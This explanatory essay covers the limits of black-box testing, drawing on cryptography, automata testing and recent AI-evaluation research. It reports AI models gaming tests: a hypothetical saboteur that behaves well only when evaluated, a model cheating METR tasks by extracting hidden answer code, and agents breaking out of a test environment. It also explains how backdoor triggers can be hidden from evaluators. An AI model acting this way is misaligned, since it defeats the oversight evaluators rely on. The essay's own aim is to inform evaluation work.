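# What Black-Box Testing Can Miss When the Tester Has Less Computing Power than the Problem Requires

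## What is a black-box test, and what limits the tester?

In black-box testing, a tester gives a system inputs and records its outputs without looking at what happens in between. Engineers test software and car exhausts this way. Much of the outside scrutiny of artificial intelligence also works like this, with an evaluator giving a model questions or tasks and judging its replies. Testers know that an untried input may produce an unexpected output. A less familiar difficulty comes from cryptography, where a tester may already have every output needed to expose a pattern and lack only the computing power to find it.

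Mathematically, the system is a function *f* that assigns an output *f(x)* to each input *x*. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) describes an AI model this way. When the outputs are actions, such as steering movements or commands to a computer, researchers usually call the function a policy. The input can include everything that has happened so far, so the description also covers a machine with a memory.

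A test is then a list of pairs, (*x*₁, *f*(*x*₁)) up to (*xₘ*, *f*(*xₘ*)), where *m* counts the queries. Srivastava separates a passive evaluator, who draws the inputs at random from a fixed source, from an adaptive one, who picks each input after seeing the earlier answers. ("Evaluator" and "tester" mean the same person here.)

Either kind of evaluator has two budgets. The query budget limits how many answers the tester sees, and the computing budget limits what the tester can work out from them, including which input to try next. Since every query takes some time, a small computing budget also limits the number of queries, but a tester with only 200 answers could still spend years of computer time analyzing them.

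Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied the query and compute budgets separately. They trained 1,650 small classifiers to sort inputs into two classes, then trained a second neural network to estimate, from a batch of queries and responses, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the second network was reasonably large. Enlarging that network cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the size of the batch. "Compute" here means the number of adjustable parameters in the second network, not its running time, so it is only a proxy for what cryptographers mean by a computing budget.

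### One small system and three ways to miss something

A simple example is a system that accepts any whole number below 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) and answers 0 or 1. It normally answers 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. This system has three variants. The coin version tosses a fair coin the first time it receives each number and repeats that answer whenever it receives the number again. The keyed version computes each answer from the number and a secret 128-bit key by a fixed, published rule, so anyone with the key can predict every answer. (Cryptographers call a suitable rule of this kind a pseudorandom function.) The one-exception version gives the wrong answer for one number and behaves normally on the rest. That number is a trigger, an input on which a system departs from its otherwise normal behaviour.

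Suppose the tester tries a billion different numbers on the one-exception version, with the exception at a secret random place. The chance of hitting the exception is about 3 in 10³⁰, so almost certainly every recorded answer is correct. The tester has too few queries to find the exception, and a faster computer would not help because the record contains no wrong answer to find.

A tester can also miss the failure in the same version because the test inputs differ from those met in use. Suppose the tester tries every number up to a million, and the trigger is the sixteen-digit account number that one customer types in every morning. More tests in the same range would never find the failure, which the customer meets daily. Srivastava writes ε for the trigger's share of the test inputs and δ for its share of the inputs in use. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that developers test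 on data with hardly any snow. For a driver in a snowy region, δ is close to 1.

That mismatch may be accidental, as with the snow, or deliberate. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode until the test ended. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use this case to point out that all such testing relies on the assumption that behaviour under test is informative about behaviour in use. In their numerical example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests, starting from even odds that it is a saboteur. If a saboteur would write insecure code 1% of the time, whether or not it was being tested, 1,000 clean results bring the odds that the assistant is one below 1 in 20,000. But if a saboteur would always behave well under test, the clean results leave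 the odds unchanged.

In the keyed version, the tester can have enough answers to determine the rule and still fail to find it. Suppose the record holds 200 answers. If wrong keys give answers that look like coin tosses, each has about one chance in 2²⁰⁰ of reproducing the whole record, and there are only 2¹²⁸ keys to consider. So almost certainly only one key fits, whereas if the record had come from the coin version, almost certainly none would. But trying every key at a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years, and for a well-designed rule nobody knows a much faster method. The tester therefore reports a coin, even though every answer follows the rule, because finding the pattern takes more computing power than the tester has.

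A tester who has found nothing cannot tell from the record alone which of these things happened, but the remedies differ. More queries of the same kind help if the trigger is uncommon among the test inputs, and new sources of inputs help if there is a mismatch. Neither does much against the keyed version, which requires either the key or vastly more computing power.

### Four definitions from cryptography

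"Too costly" needs a precise meaning, and cryptographers supply one by letting the problem grow. Write *n* for its size, for instance the number of bits in the key (128 above). They call a method efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time *T(n)* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*:

$$T(n) \le c\,n^{k} \quad \text{for some constants } c, k \text{ and every } n \ge 1.$$

Long multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes roughly *n*² single-digit steps, which is efficient. Trying all *n*-bit keys is inefficient because it takes up to 2ⁿ steps, which eventually outgrows every power of *n*. An efficient method may use randomness.

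A quantity is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial:

$$\varepsilon(n) < \frac{1}{n^{k}} \quad \text{for every } k, \text{ once } n \text{ is large enough.}$$

So 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/*n*¹⁰⁰ is not, even though it looks tiny. Cryptographers draw the line there because a tester cannot turn a negligible advantage into a useful one by repeating an efficient test any polynomial number of times.

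The edge in question is the tester's advantage. Put a tester *D* in front of one of two systems, *A* or *B*, and let *D* output 1 for the verdict "this is *A*". The advantage is the difference between how often *D* says so when it is true and how often when it is false. The two systems are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient tester has more than a negligible advantage:

$$\bigl|\Pr[D^{A}=1]-\Pr[D^{B}=1]\bigr| \le \mathrm{negl}(n) \quad \text{for every efficient } D.$$

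The superscript means that *D* may query the system. Under this definition, the keyed version and the coin version are indistinguishable, provided the keyed rule is a good one. The one-exception version and a normal system are also indistinguishable, because an efficient tester has time for only polynomially many queries, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of hitting a randomly placed trigger. The term therefore doesn't tell us whether the tester was limited by computing power or by the number of queries. We can find out by imagining a tester with unlimited computing power and the same 200 queries. It could distinguish the keyed version from the coin version, but it would almost certainly still miss the single exception.

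The last definition concerns the raw material from which cryptographers make such rules. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to undo. More exactly, *g* is one-way if an efficient method computes it and, for a random input *x* of size *n*, no efficient method *A* that receives *g(x)* has more than a negligible chance of finding any input with that same output:

$$\Pr\bigl[g(A(g(x))) = g(x)\bigr] \le \mathrm{negl}(n) \quad \text{for every efficient } A.$$

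Multiplication of two large random primes is the standard candidate for a one-way function. It is easy to work out that 89 × 97 is 8,633, but finding 89 and 97 from 8,633 takes some searching. With primes of several hundred digits, a computer still multiplies in a small fraction of a second, while no publicly known method for ordinary computers factors the product in polynomial time. The inputs are prime because the product of two random whole numbers is even three times out of four, which immediately gives 2 as a factor. A large enough quantum computer could factor efficiently, using a method that Peter Shor published in 1994, but cryptographers have other candidates that nobody knows how to invert efficiently even with a quantum computer.

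Nobody has proved that any of these functions is one-way, or even that one-way functions exist. Most cryptographers believe they do, mainly because decades of attempts to break the leading candidates have failed. A proof would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP, by showing that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but that no efficient method can find. Proving that P does not equal NP might not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because a one-way function must be hard to invert on random inputs, not only in the worst case. Results that rely on one-way functions therefore hold only if such functions exist.

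These results also describe how the required work grows as the problem gets larger. By themselves, they don't show how long a particular tester with a particular machine would take to find a 128-bit key. Estimating that time requires counting steps, as with the 10¹⁹ years above.

### What evaluators of AI systems can see

A tester with black-box access can only choose inputs and see outputs. A tester with white-box access can read the system's full description, which for a neural network is mainly its weights, the numbers set by training. For the small system above, a tester with white-box access could read the key if the program contained it in readable form.

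People who evaluate AI systems use these terms a little more loosely. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count access as black-box even when evaluators can use a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, switch off safety filters, and read the model's "chain of thought", the intermediate reasoning it writes before a reply. Grey-box access also lets evaluators, for example, see the probabilities the model assigned to each word and train it further on their own data. With white-box access, they can also see all the activations, which are the internal values the network computes on its way to an answer, and alter them.

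How much access matters depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues had a simulated developer sometimes report the model's real answer to a different, carefully chosen input. An evaluator who saw only the final 0 or 1 did no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters the experimenters allowed. Detection improved when the evaluator could see the score behind the answer, and improved again when some of the network's inner layers were visible. Access to internals had added little when the evaluator was measuring the gap between two groups, which is a difference in average outputs.

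*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, through an API, a programming interface that accepts queries and returns answers. Limited calendar time also reduces both budgets. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

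METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. What it received is a fair example of what outside evaluators get. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to running the model as an agent, and answers to a questionnaire. All of this model access is black-box in the loose sense. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the evaluation before publication.

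Evaluators can see a model's outputs and still find them hard to interpret. METR wanted to estimate the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR regarded neither as a robust measurement. The evaluators had caught the cheating, and their difficulty was deciding what it meant, which did not involve cryptography.

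Since then, some companies have agreed to give outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In November OpenAI reached an agreement with four organisations, which may receive model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' scopes were very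 narrow.

Employee-level access is not the same as white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* reserves "white-box" for access to full activations, weights and architecture, so the lack of access to architecture is enough to keep the arrangement at Anthropic from qualifying. It classes source code, training data and internal test results separately, as "outside-the-box". An evaluator can also have a lot of inside information but be unable to query the model. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers could not query the main model involved.

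## How much can a tester miss through having too few queries?

Even a tester with unlimited computing power can miss a fault that no query has triggered, as in the one-exception version of the small system above. Edward Moore studied this kind of tester in his 1956 paper "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines". In his thought experiments, an experimenter feeds inputs to a sealed machine with a finite number of internal states and watches its outputs to try to work out what is inside.

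Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that Moore was not looking for practical methods. One of his examples, a machine that works like a combination lock, shows the difficulty. A lock with 40 binary steps has a start state and 40 more states, one for each correct digit entered so far. The right digit moves the lock forward by one state, and a wrong digit sends it back to the start. A lamp lights only when the lock reaches the last state.

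This lock has only 41 states but 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and each failed attempt rules out only one. Typing one long stream of digits still tests at most one combination per digit, because each new digit completes only one block of 40. At a million digits a second, the worst case takes about 13 days. An 80-step lock has 81 states, and its worst case takes about 38 billion years. Knowing everything about the design except the combination doesn't shorten the worst case, and neither does thinking faster.

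The lock is hard to open because each attempt reveals so little information. If it clicked after every correct digit, the tester could find the digits one by one and open it within 41 attempts, even though the number of combinations would be the same.

In the 1980s Dana Angluin used the lock to prove a theorem about learning. Her learner tries to identify an unknown finite-state machine through membership queries, in which it submits a string of inputs and is told whether the machine accepts it (for the lock, whether the lamp lights). For a lock with *n* steps, an opponent who hasn't yet settled on a combination can answer "no" to every query. Each "no" rules out one combination. While two remain, the opponent can still pick either, so a learner who has to be certain needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case. This holds even if the learner has unlimited computing time. Guessing at random helps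 little, since a learner who has tried half of the combinations has only an even chance of having found the right one.

Angluin also showed that a learner can identify any finite-state machine efficiently if a teacher checks each of its conjectures and supplies an input on which a wrong one fails. For the lock, that input is the combination, so the learner no longer has to search for it. A learner without a teacher can check conjectures on random inputs instead, but it would almost certainly settle for "the lamp never lights", which is wrong for only one of the 1.1 trillion possible 40-digit strings.

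### Test suites that catch every fault of a certain kind

Engineers usually have an easier task than Moore's experimenter. They have a specification in the form of a finite-state machine and want to know whether a system behaves the same way. But no finite set of tests can show by itself that it does. As Vaandrager and Melse explain, if the longest test has *N* inputs, a faulty system can follow the specification for *N* inputs and depart from it afterwards.

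Testers therefore start from an assumption about which machines the system might be, called a fault domain. The usual one is that the system has at most *k* more states than the specification. Under that assumption, M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently showed how to build a complete test suite, meaning one that every faulty machine in the fault domain fails. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) gives their construction, the W-method, as a formula:

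$$T = P \cdot I^{\le k+1} \cdot W$$

Each test joins three input sequences end to end. The first comes from *P*, a set of sequences that together reach every state of the specification. The second is any sequence of up to *k* + 1 inputs. The third comes from *W*, a set of sequences whose outputs distinguish any two states of the specification. The second sequence covers the extra states. If there are at most *k* of them, each is within *k* inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach, and adding each possible input in turn tests every transition out of it.

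Vaandrager and Melse use the example of a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked and has two inputs, inserting a coin and pushing the bar. *P* needs only "do nothing" and "insert a coin", and *W* needs only "push", because the bar gives way only when the turnstile is unlocked. If the tester assumes no extra states, the formula gives five short tests. With ten extra states it gives 6,143, and with forty it gives about 6.6 trillion.

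Vaandrager and Melse find the popularity of such suites "somewhat surprising" because someone testing a sealed system usually has no good reason to think that *k* is small. Each yes-or-no variable added to a program can double its number of states, so ten could give the turnstile 2,048 states instead of two. Frederick Hennie had already asked in 1964 for tests that would remain practical when the number of states could grow appreciably.

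Vaandrager and Melse limit how deep the extra states lie instead of how many there are. They assume that the tester can reach every state of the system by following a sequence from a fixed set, such as *P*, and then giving at most *k* more inputs. For the turnstile with *k* = 10, this allows machines with up to 3,071 states. They prove that the W-method and several related methods catch every fault in this class without additional tests, while three other well-known methods can miss some. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) proves a similar theorem for a broader family of machines. It also gives an example in which the depth assumption, with *k* = 0, excludes some machines with no more states than the specification.

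The new assumption also excludes the combination lock. A turnstile with a 40-step lock behind it has only about forty extra states, but reaching the last one takes forty inputs. A tester who assumes that every extra state can be reached within ten inputs will wrongly pass the turnstile.

### How many random tests does a low failure rate need?

A tester who cannot rule out every fault may still be able to show that faults are uncommon. Suppose that a share ε of the inputs met in use makes the system fail, and that the tester draws *m* inputs independently from the same source. Each input misses the fault with probability 1 − ε, so the chance that all of them miss it is

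$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-m\varepsilon}.$$

To push this chance below 5%, the tester needs *m*ε to be at least ln 20, or about 3. At a fault rate of one in 1,000, that means about 3,000 tests (Srivastava calculates 2,996), and 99% confidence requires 4,606. The first failure takes 1,000 tests to appear on average, but a tester who runs only 1,000 will miss the fault 37% of the time.

This rule works for systems of any size and needs no assumption about hidden states, but it gives only an upper bound on how often the system fails. Three thousand tests without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but hardly any evidence that it is below one in a million. If people use the system a billion times a day, a rate of one in a million means a thousand failures a day. The rule holds only if the tester can recognise a failure and draws test inputs from the same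 source as the inputs in real use.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA worked out what this means for life-critical software in their 1993 paper "The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software". An aircraft's most critical functions may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours of failure-free running, or 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 342 years.

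Butler and Finelli then considered two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but they found that this still required far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a vote among their outputs. If each of two versions fails once in 30,000 hours and they fail independently, they fail together only about once in a billion hours. But confirming that they fail independently at such low rates would again take an impossible amount of testing. Evidence for failure rates this low therefore has to come from something other than running the system.

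### Does it help to choose the inputs cleverly?

The sampling rule assumes that the test inputs resemble the inputs in use. Srivastava's February 2026 preprint drops that assumption and asks how badly an evaluator may misjudge the system's average loss in use, where loss runs from 0 for harmless to 1 for the worst outcome. For a passive evaluator, whose inputs are random draws, Srivastava proves that every method of estimation has an average error, in the worst case, of at least

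$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

As before, ε is the trigger's share of the test inputs, δ is its share of the inputs in use, and *m* is the number of queries. *L* is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and other inputs.

The proof compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except on triggers, which make its average loss in use at least δ*L* higher. With probability (1 − ε)*ᵐ* no test input is a trigger, and both models produce the same record. The evaluator must then give both the same estimate, which can't be close to both average losses because they are at least δ*L* apart. The 4 comes from Srivastava's way of counting these errors, and a slightly sharper count would replace it with 2.

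For example, if triggers make up one test input in 10,000 but half of the inputs in use, and *L* = 0.8, the two models' average losses differ by 0.4. After 1,000 queries, the evaluator's average error is still 0.09 or more for at least one of the models.

Most of that error comes from the mismatch between test and use. If test inputs came from the same source as inputs in use, δ would equal ε. With 1,000 queries, Srivastava's expression would then be at most about *L*/10,000, whatever ε is, because a trigger that a thousand tests are likely to miss is also uncommon in use. Having too few queries therefore hides only rare failures, unless the test inputs also differ from the real ones.

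An adaptive evaluator, who chooses the inputs, could try snow or anything else that seems under-tested. To defeat this evaluator, Srivastava scatters the triggers with a hash function *h*, which assigns each input a number between 0 and 1 that has no visible relation to the input's meaning. An input *x* is a trigger if *h*(*x*) is less than ε. Inputs that resemble a trigger are no more likely than others to be triggers.

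Srivastava picks *h* at random from a family in which the values at any *m* different inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. So however the evaluator chooses the next input, and however many earlier ones have missed, it has a chance ε of being a trigger. The chance of hitting any trigger in *m* queries is at most *m*ε. Until that happens, all the answers are the same as a safe model's, so there is nothing in them to guide the search. The resulting bound on the error is

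$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

No amount of computing power would help the tester here. One suitable family consists of polynomials with *m* random coefficients, because a polynomial's values at fewer than *m* inputs reveal nothing about its value at any other input. However, whoever hides the triggers needs about as many random coefficients as the tester has queries, so hiding them from a tester with a million queries takes about a million coefficients.

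This second bound starts with ε instead of δ because a random hash scatters triggers evenly over all possible inputs. On average, triggers therefore make up the same share ε of the inputs in use as of any other collection of inputs, and the models' average losses differ by only ε*L*. With the numbers from the example, the adaptive bound is about 0.00002, roughly 5,000 times smaller than the passive one. To make such scattered triggers common in use, whoever supplies the inputs would have to know where the triggers are. Srivastava constructs that situation in a further theorem, which relies on a cryptographic secret and on limits to the evaluator's computing time.

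This single-author preprint is unpolished in places (the proof of another of its theorems still contains an abandoned first attempt), but the two bounds rest on short, standard arguments. Srivastava built the models to be as hard to test as possible and says that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way.

### Many policies with the same reward

Ordinary training can also allow differences between systems that a tester would struggle to find. In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy by trying actions and receiving rewards. Many policies may earn the same reward and differ only in situations where their actions don't affect it. In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (June 2026), Shihab, Akter and Sharma asked how many queries an auditor needs to find out which of these policies a system has. In each query, the auditor names a situation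 and sees which action the policy chooses there.

Their main bound needs two conditions. There must be *M* near-optimal policies whose overall behaviour differs by more than a set amount. And in every situation, all but at most *b* of those policies must respond in the same, ordinary way. Then *n* queries can single out at most *nb* policies, and if the right one isn't among them, the auditor has to guess from the rest. The chance of naming the right policy is therefore at most

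$$\frac{nb+1}{M}.$$

Shihab and colleagues construct a case that meets both conditions. A starting point leads at random to one of *M* corridors, every action earns the same reward, and each policy does something unusual in just one corridor. With 1,024 corridors, an auditor needs 921 queries to identify the policy with 90% probability. The search works like the combination lock. It is also close to the sampling rule, because the unusual corridor turns up in one run out of 1,024 and an auditor who picks the corridors mainly avoids visiting the same one twice.

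The number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of policies. The word "exponentially" in the title refers to growth in what Shihab and colleagues call capacity, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable policies. For the 1,024 corridors, the capacity is 10.

High capacity alone doesn't make auditing hard. Shihab and colleagues also consider a robot that crosses an 8-by-8 grid by a shortest route. There are 3,432 equally good routes, but an auditor who asks which way the robot goes from each square along its route will know the whole route after 14 queries. The second condition fails here because half of the routes start by going right and half by going down, so the first answer eliminates half of them.

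Auditing becomes even harder if the policy acts partly at random and the auditor sees only one sampled action per query. Suppose a policy might misbehave in any of 64 places, and misbehaving means choosing an action 54% of the time instead of 50%. Under the scaling that Shihab and colleagues use, an auditor needs on the order of 40,000 samples just to tell whether anything is wrong.

They propose changing the training so that fewer policies count as near-optimal. The developer chooses a trusted reference policy that earns the highest possible reward, and subtracts from every other policy's score a penalty of λ times its distance from the reference. Distance measures how differently the two policies divide their time among situations and actions. Since no policy can earn more than the reference, any policy whose score is within α of the reference's is at most α/λ away from it. On a 6-by-6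 grid with α = 0.01, 252 routes are near-optimal when there is no penalty, 16 when λ is 0.02, and only the reference route when λ is 0.1.

Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that someone must first establish that the reference is trustworthy, and that the distance is hard to measure in large systems. Even when the distance is small, a policy can still depart from the reference on a small share of occasions, as it would with a rare trigger.

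### Can a tester use questions the model has already seen?

All the counts so far are based on the assumption that the model has not seen the test questions before. Developers now train large models on much of the internet, which may include the test questions and their answers. A model that has memorised a thousand test answers may get all of them right and still do badly on everything else. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks when an evaluator can still estimate a model's performance if the model's developer had access to every test sample.

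If the evaluator sees only the model's answers to those samples, how much it can miss depends on whether a few inputs account for most of the use. Talwar imagines two models that give the same answers on all the samples, one of which does well on every other input and the other badly. No evaluator can tell them apart, however much computing time it has, so its estimate for at least one of them must be wrong by at least half the difference between their true scores. That difference is large whenever the samples leave out a large share of the inputs in use.

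If a few inputs make up most of a program's use, memorisation matters much less. Talwar cites a count of 4.2 billion word occurrences on Reddit, in which 1,000 words made up nearly three quarters of the total and 100,000 words nearly 99%. An evaluator could use the common words to test a program that reads single words aloud, even if its developer had trained it on exactly those words. Similarly, a transit agency's chatbot should answer "How much is a monthly pass?" correctly, and it doesn't matter whether it memorised the answer.

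To estimate a score to within α, an evaluator with fresh samples needs a number proportional to 1/α². Without fresh samples, the number can rise to about *k*/α², where *k* is now the number of common inputs. For an accuracy of 0.05 and 1,000 common inputs, this means hundreds of thousands of samples instead of hundreds, ignoring constant factors. Talwar also shows that the evaluator can estimate from the samples how concentrated the inputs are, and then state limits on the score that hold with high probability even when the inputs are widely spread. In that case, though, the limits may be too far apart to be useful.

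The evaluator can do better by putting new questions to the model, even without knowing the right answers. For this Talwar uses self-correctors, a tool from research on program testing, which need some knowledge of what kind of rule the right answers follow. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, all equally likely, and the correct rule is a parity: it outputs 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1, and the evaluator doesn't know which bits count. Every parity *c* satisfies

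$$c(x) = c(x \oplus r) \oplus c(r),$$

where ⊕ means adding bit by bit and ignoring carries. To check the model on a leaked sample *x*, the evaluator picks a random string *r* and asks the model about *r* and *x* ⊕ *r* instead. Each of these looks like any other random input, so having memorised the answer to *x* is no help. If the model really follows a different parity and has merely memorised the samples, the combined answers will disagree with the known labels about half of the time.

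The evaluator still needs some correct labels. Talwar proves that, however many unlabelled questions the evaluator asks, the error cannot shrink to zero without enough labelled samples to determine the rule, about *d* for parities of *d* bits. An evaluator with that many could in principle work out the rule and use it in place of the model. But researchers believe that no efficient method can learn the parity if a small share of the labels are wrong. Talwar's evaluator remains efficient in that case because it only has to compare the model's answers with the labels.

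## Can a regularity run through every output and still look like chance?

A tester who can choose the inputs can easily learn a parity, even if a few of the answers are wrong. The tester asks about many pairs of inputs that differ in a single bit. If the parity includes that bit, the two answers usually differ, and otherwise they usually agree. Only a learner limited to random examples gets stuck. Cryptographers have designed other rules that seem to resist even a tester who chooses the inputs, such as the rule behind the keyed version of the small system.

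Alan Turing described a system like this in 1950. He had written a small program for a computer in Manchester that took one sixteen-digit number and replied with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict new ones. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) opens by quoting his challenge, then shows how to build such a program from any one-way function and proves that predicting its replies would require inverting that function.

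### Pseudorandom generators and functions

The construction starts from a pseudorandom generator, an efficient program *G* that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string without using any further randomness. No efficient tester *D* may have more than a negligible advantage in telling the result from a truly random string of the same length:

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(G(s))=1]-\Pr[D(r)=1]\bigr| \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

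Here *s* is a random seed of *n* bits and *r* is the truly random string. If *G* turns 128 bits into 256, it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. A tester with unlimited time could list every string *G* can produce and check whether a given string is on the list, which a random string almost never is. The definition allows for such a test because it requires only that efficient tests fail.

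Many ordinary random-number generators don't meet this standard. A linear congruential generator multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third constant. The results can look statistically random, but Goldreich and colleagues note that an observer can easily compute the next number from the earlier ones without being told the constants. Manuel Blum and Micali therefore required that no efficient method guess the next bit from the preceding ones noticeably better than chance. Andrew Yao proved that a generator with this property passes every other efficient test.

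A tester can read a generator's entire output. For a system that answers questions, cryptographers instead use a pseudorandom function, which is a family of functions *F*ₛ with one member for each key *s*. Anyone with the key can compute *F*ₛ(*x*) efficiently. If the key is chosen at random, no efficient tester that queries the function at inputs of its choice can tell it from a truly random function *R*, just as no such tester can tell the keyed version of the small system from the coin version.

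In their survey *Pseudorandom Functions*, Bogdanov and Rosen suggest thinking of the complete table of *F*ₛ's answers as generator output that is far too long for the tester to read, so the tester has to choose where to look. A table of random 128-bit answers to all 128-bit questions would take up about 4 × 10⁴⁰ bits, while the key takes up only 128 bits.

Goldreich and colleagues use an exam to show how demanding the definition is. After asking as many questions as it has time for, the tester names a new input and receives the function's answer and a random number, in random order. If the function meets the definition, the tester can't pick out the real answer noticeably more than half of the time, so it can't recognise a correct prediction, let alone make one.

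As with the keyed version, a tester with unlimited time would have enough data to predict *F*ₛ. But no efficient learner can, because, as Bogdanov and Rosen explain, the tester could use such a learner to tell *F*ₛ from *R*. The tester would train it on some answers, have it predict one more, and check the prediction, which would usually be right for *F*ₛ but only a guess for *R*.

### A walk down a binary tree

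Goldreich and colleagues build the function from a generator that doubles the length of its seed. Call the two halves of its output *G*₀(*s*) and *G*₁(*s*), each as long as *s*. Now picture a tree with the key *s* at the top. Below each value *v* in the tree are two more, *G*₀(*v*) on the left and *G*₁(*v*) on the right. To answer a question, the system reads its bits one at a time, going left for 0 and right for 1, and outputs the value at the bottom:

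$$F_s(x_1x_2\cdots x_n)=G_{x_n}\bigl(\cdots G_{x_2}(G_{x_1}(s))\cdots\bigr).$$

For the three-bit question 101, the system applies *G* to the key and keeps the right half, applies *G* to that and keeps the left half, then applies *G* again and keeps the right half. With 128-bit questions, the tree has 2¹²⁸ values in its bottom row, but the system never needs to compute the whole tree because each answer takes 128 successive uses of *G*.

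Questions 100 and 101 follow the same path until the last step, so their answers are the two halves of a single output of *G*. If *G* is a good generator, those halves look like two unrelated random strings. It is harder to show that many answers look random together when the tester picks the questions and the values higher up the tree are only pseudorandom. Cryptographers prove it with a hybrid argument, which changes the real system into a random one in steps too small for a tester to notice.

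Suppose a tester with *q* queries can tell *F*ₛ from a random function with advantage δ. In a series of systems numbered from 0 to *n*, system *i* ignores the rows of the tree above row *i*, puts a fresh random value at every position in row *i*, and uses *G* from there down. System 0 is *F*ₛ, because only the key is random, and system *n* is a random function, because the whole bottom row is random. The tester's advantages between neighbouring systems add up to at least δ over the *n* steps, so they average at least δ/*n*.

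Two neighbouring systems differ in only one row. Below each random value, one system has the two halves of an output of *G*, and the other has two independent random values. The tester's *q* queries pass through at most *q* of these pairs. The argument replaces the pairs one at a time, which splits the gap again into *q* smaller steps. The lemma behind this step, as MIT's graduate cryptography course teaches it, is that an advantage of ε against *L* outputs of a generator gives an advantage of at least ε/*L* against a single output.

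Each of the smallest steps changes just one string from an output of *G* to a random string. Anyone who wants to know which kind a particular string is can therefore choose a row and a pair at random, put the string there, and let the tester question the resulting system. The tester's verdict then gives an advantage against the generator of about

$$\frac{\delta}{nq}.$$

If *G* is a good generator, this has to be negligible. Since *n* and *q* are at most polynomial, δ must be negligible too.

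The formula also gives concrete bounds. Suppose that nobody can gain an advantage of more than 2⁻⁸⁰ against *G* in the time needed to run the tester and simulate the answers. With 128-bit questions and a billion queries, δ is at most about 10⁻¹³. With 10¹⁸ queries, the bound weakens to about 10⁻⁴.

Trying all 2¹²⁸ keys would take about 10¹³ years even at 10¹⁸ keys a second, a million times the speed assumed in the first section. But checking a guessed key against a few answers is quick. Bogdanov and Rosen point out that pseudorandom functions therefore cannot exist if P equals NP, because an efficient method would then find the key whenever there was one.

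### How much pattern there is depends on the observer

Whether something looks random can depend on the observer's resources, even without cryptography. In *Pseudointelligence*, Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) imagine that Tessa tosses a coin and Obi calls it. The toss is fair if Obi has only his eyesight. If he also has sensors that measure the start of the toss and a computer fast enough to predict the landing, Tessa should refuse to play, even with the same coin. Murty and colleagues argue that claims about what a language model can do also depend on the evaluator, so such claims should specify who the evaluator was and what resources they had.

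Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put numbers on this dependence. They ask how much of some data looks random, and how much looks like learnable structure, to an observer with a limited amount of computing time. Their observer chooses a program *P* that assigns a probability to every possible string of *n* bits and takes at most *T*(*n*) steps to do so. A string to which *P* gives probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits to write down in a code based on *P*, so a good model makes the data shorter. But a more complicated model takes more bits to write down itself. The best program *P*\* for a random string *X* minimises the total:

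$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\Bigl\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the epiplexity of *X*, and the average length of the data under it the time-bounded entropy:

$$S_T(X)=|P^{*}|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P^{*}(X)}\bigr].$$

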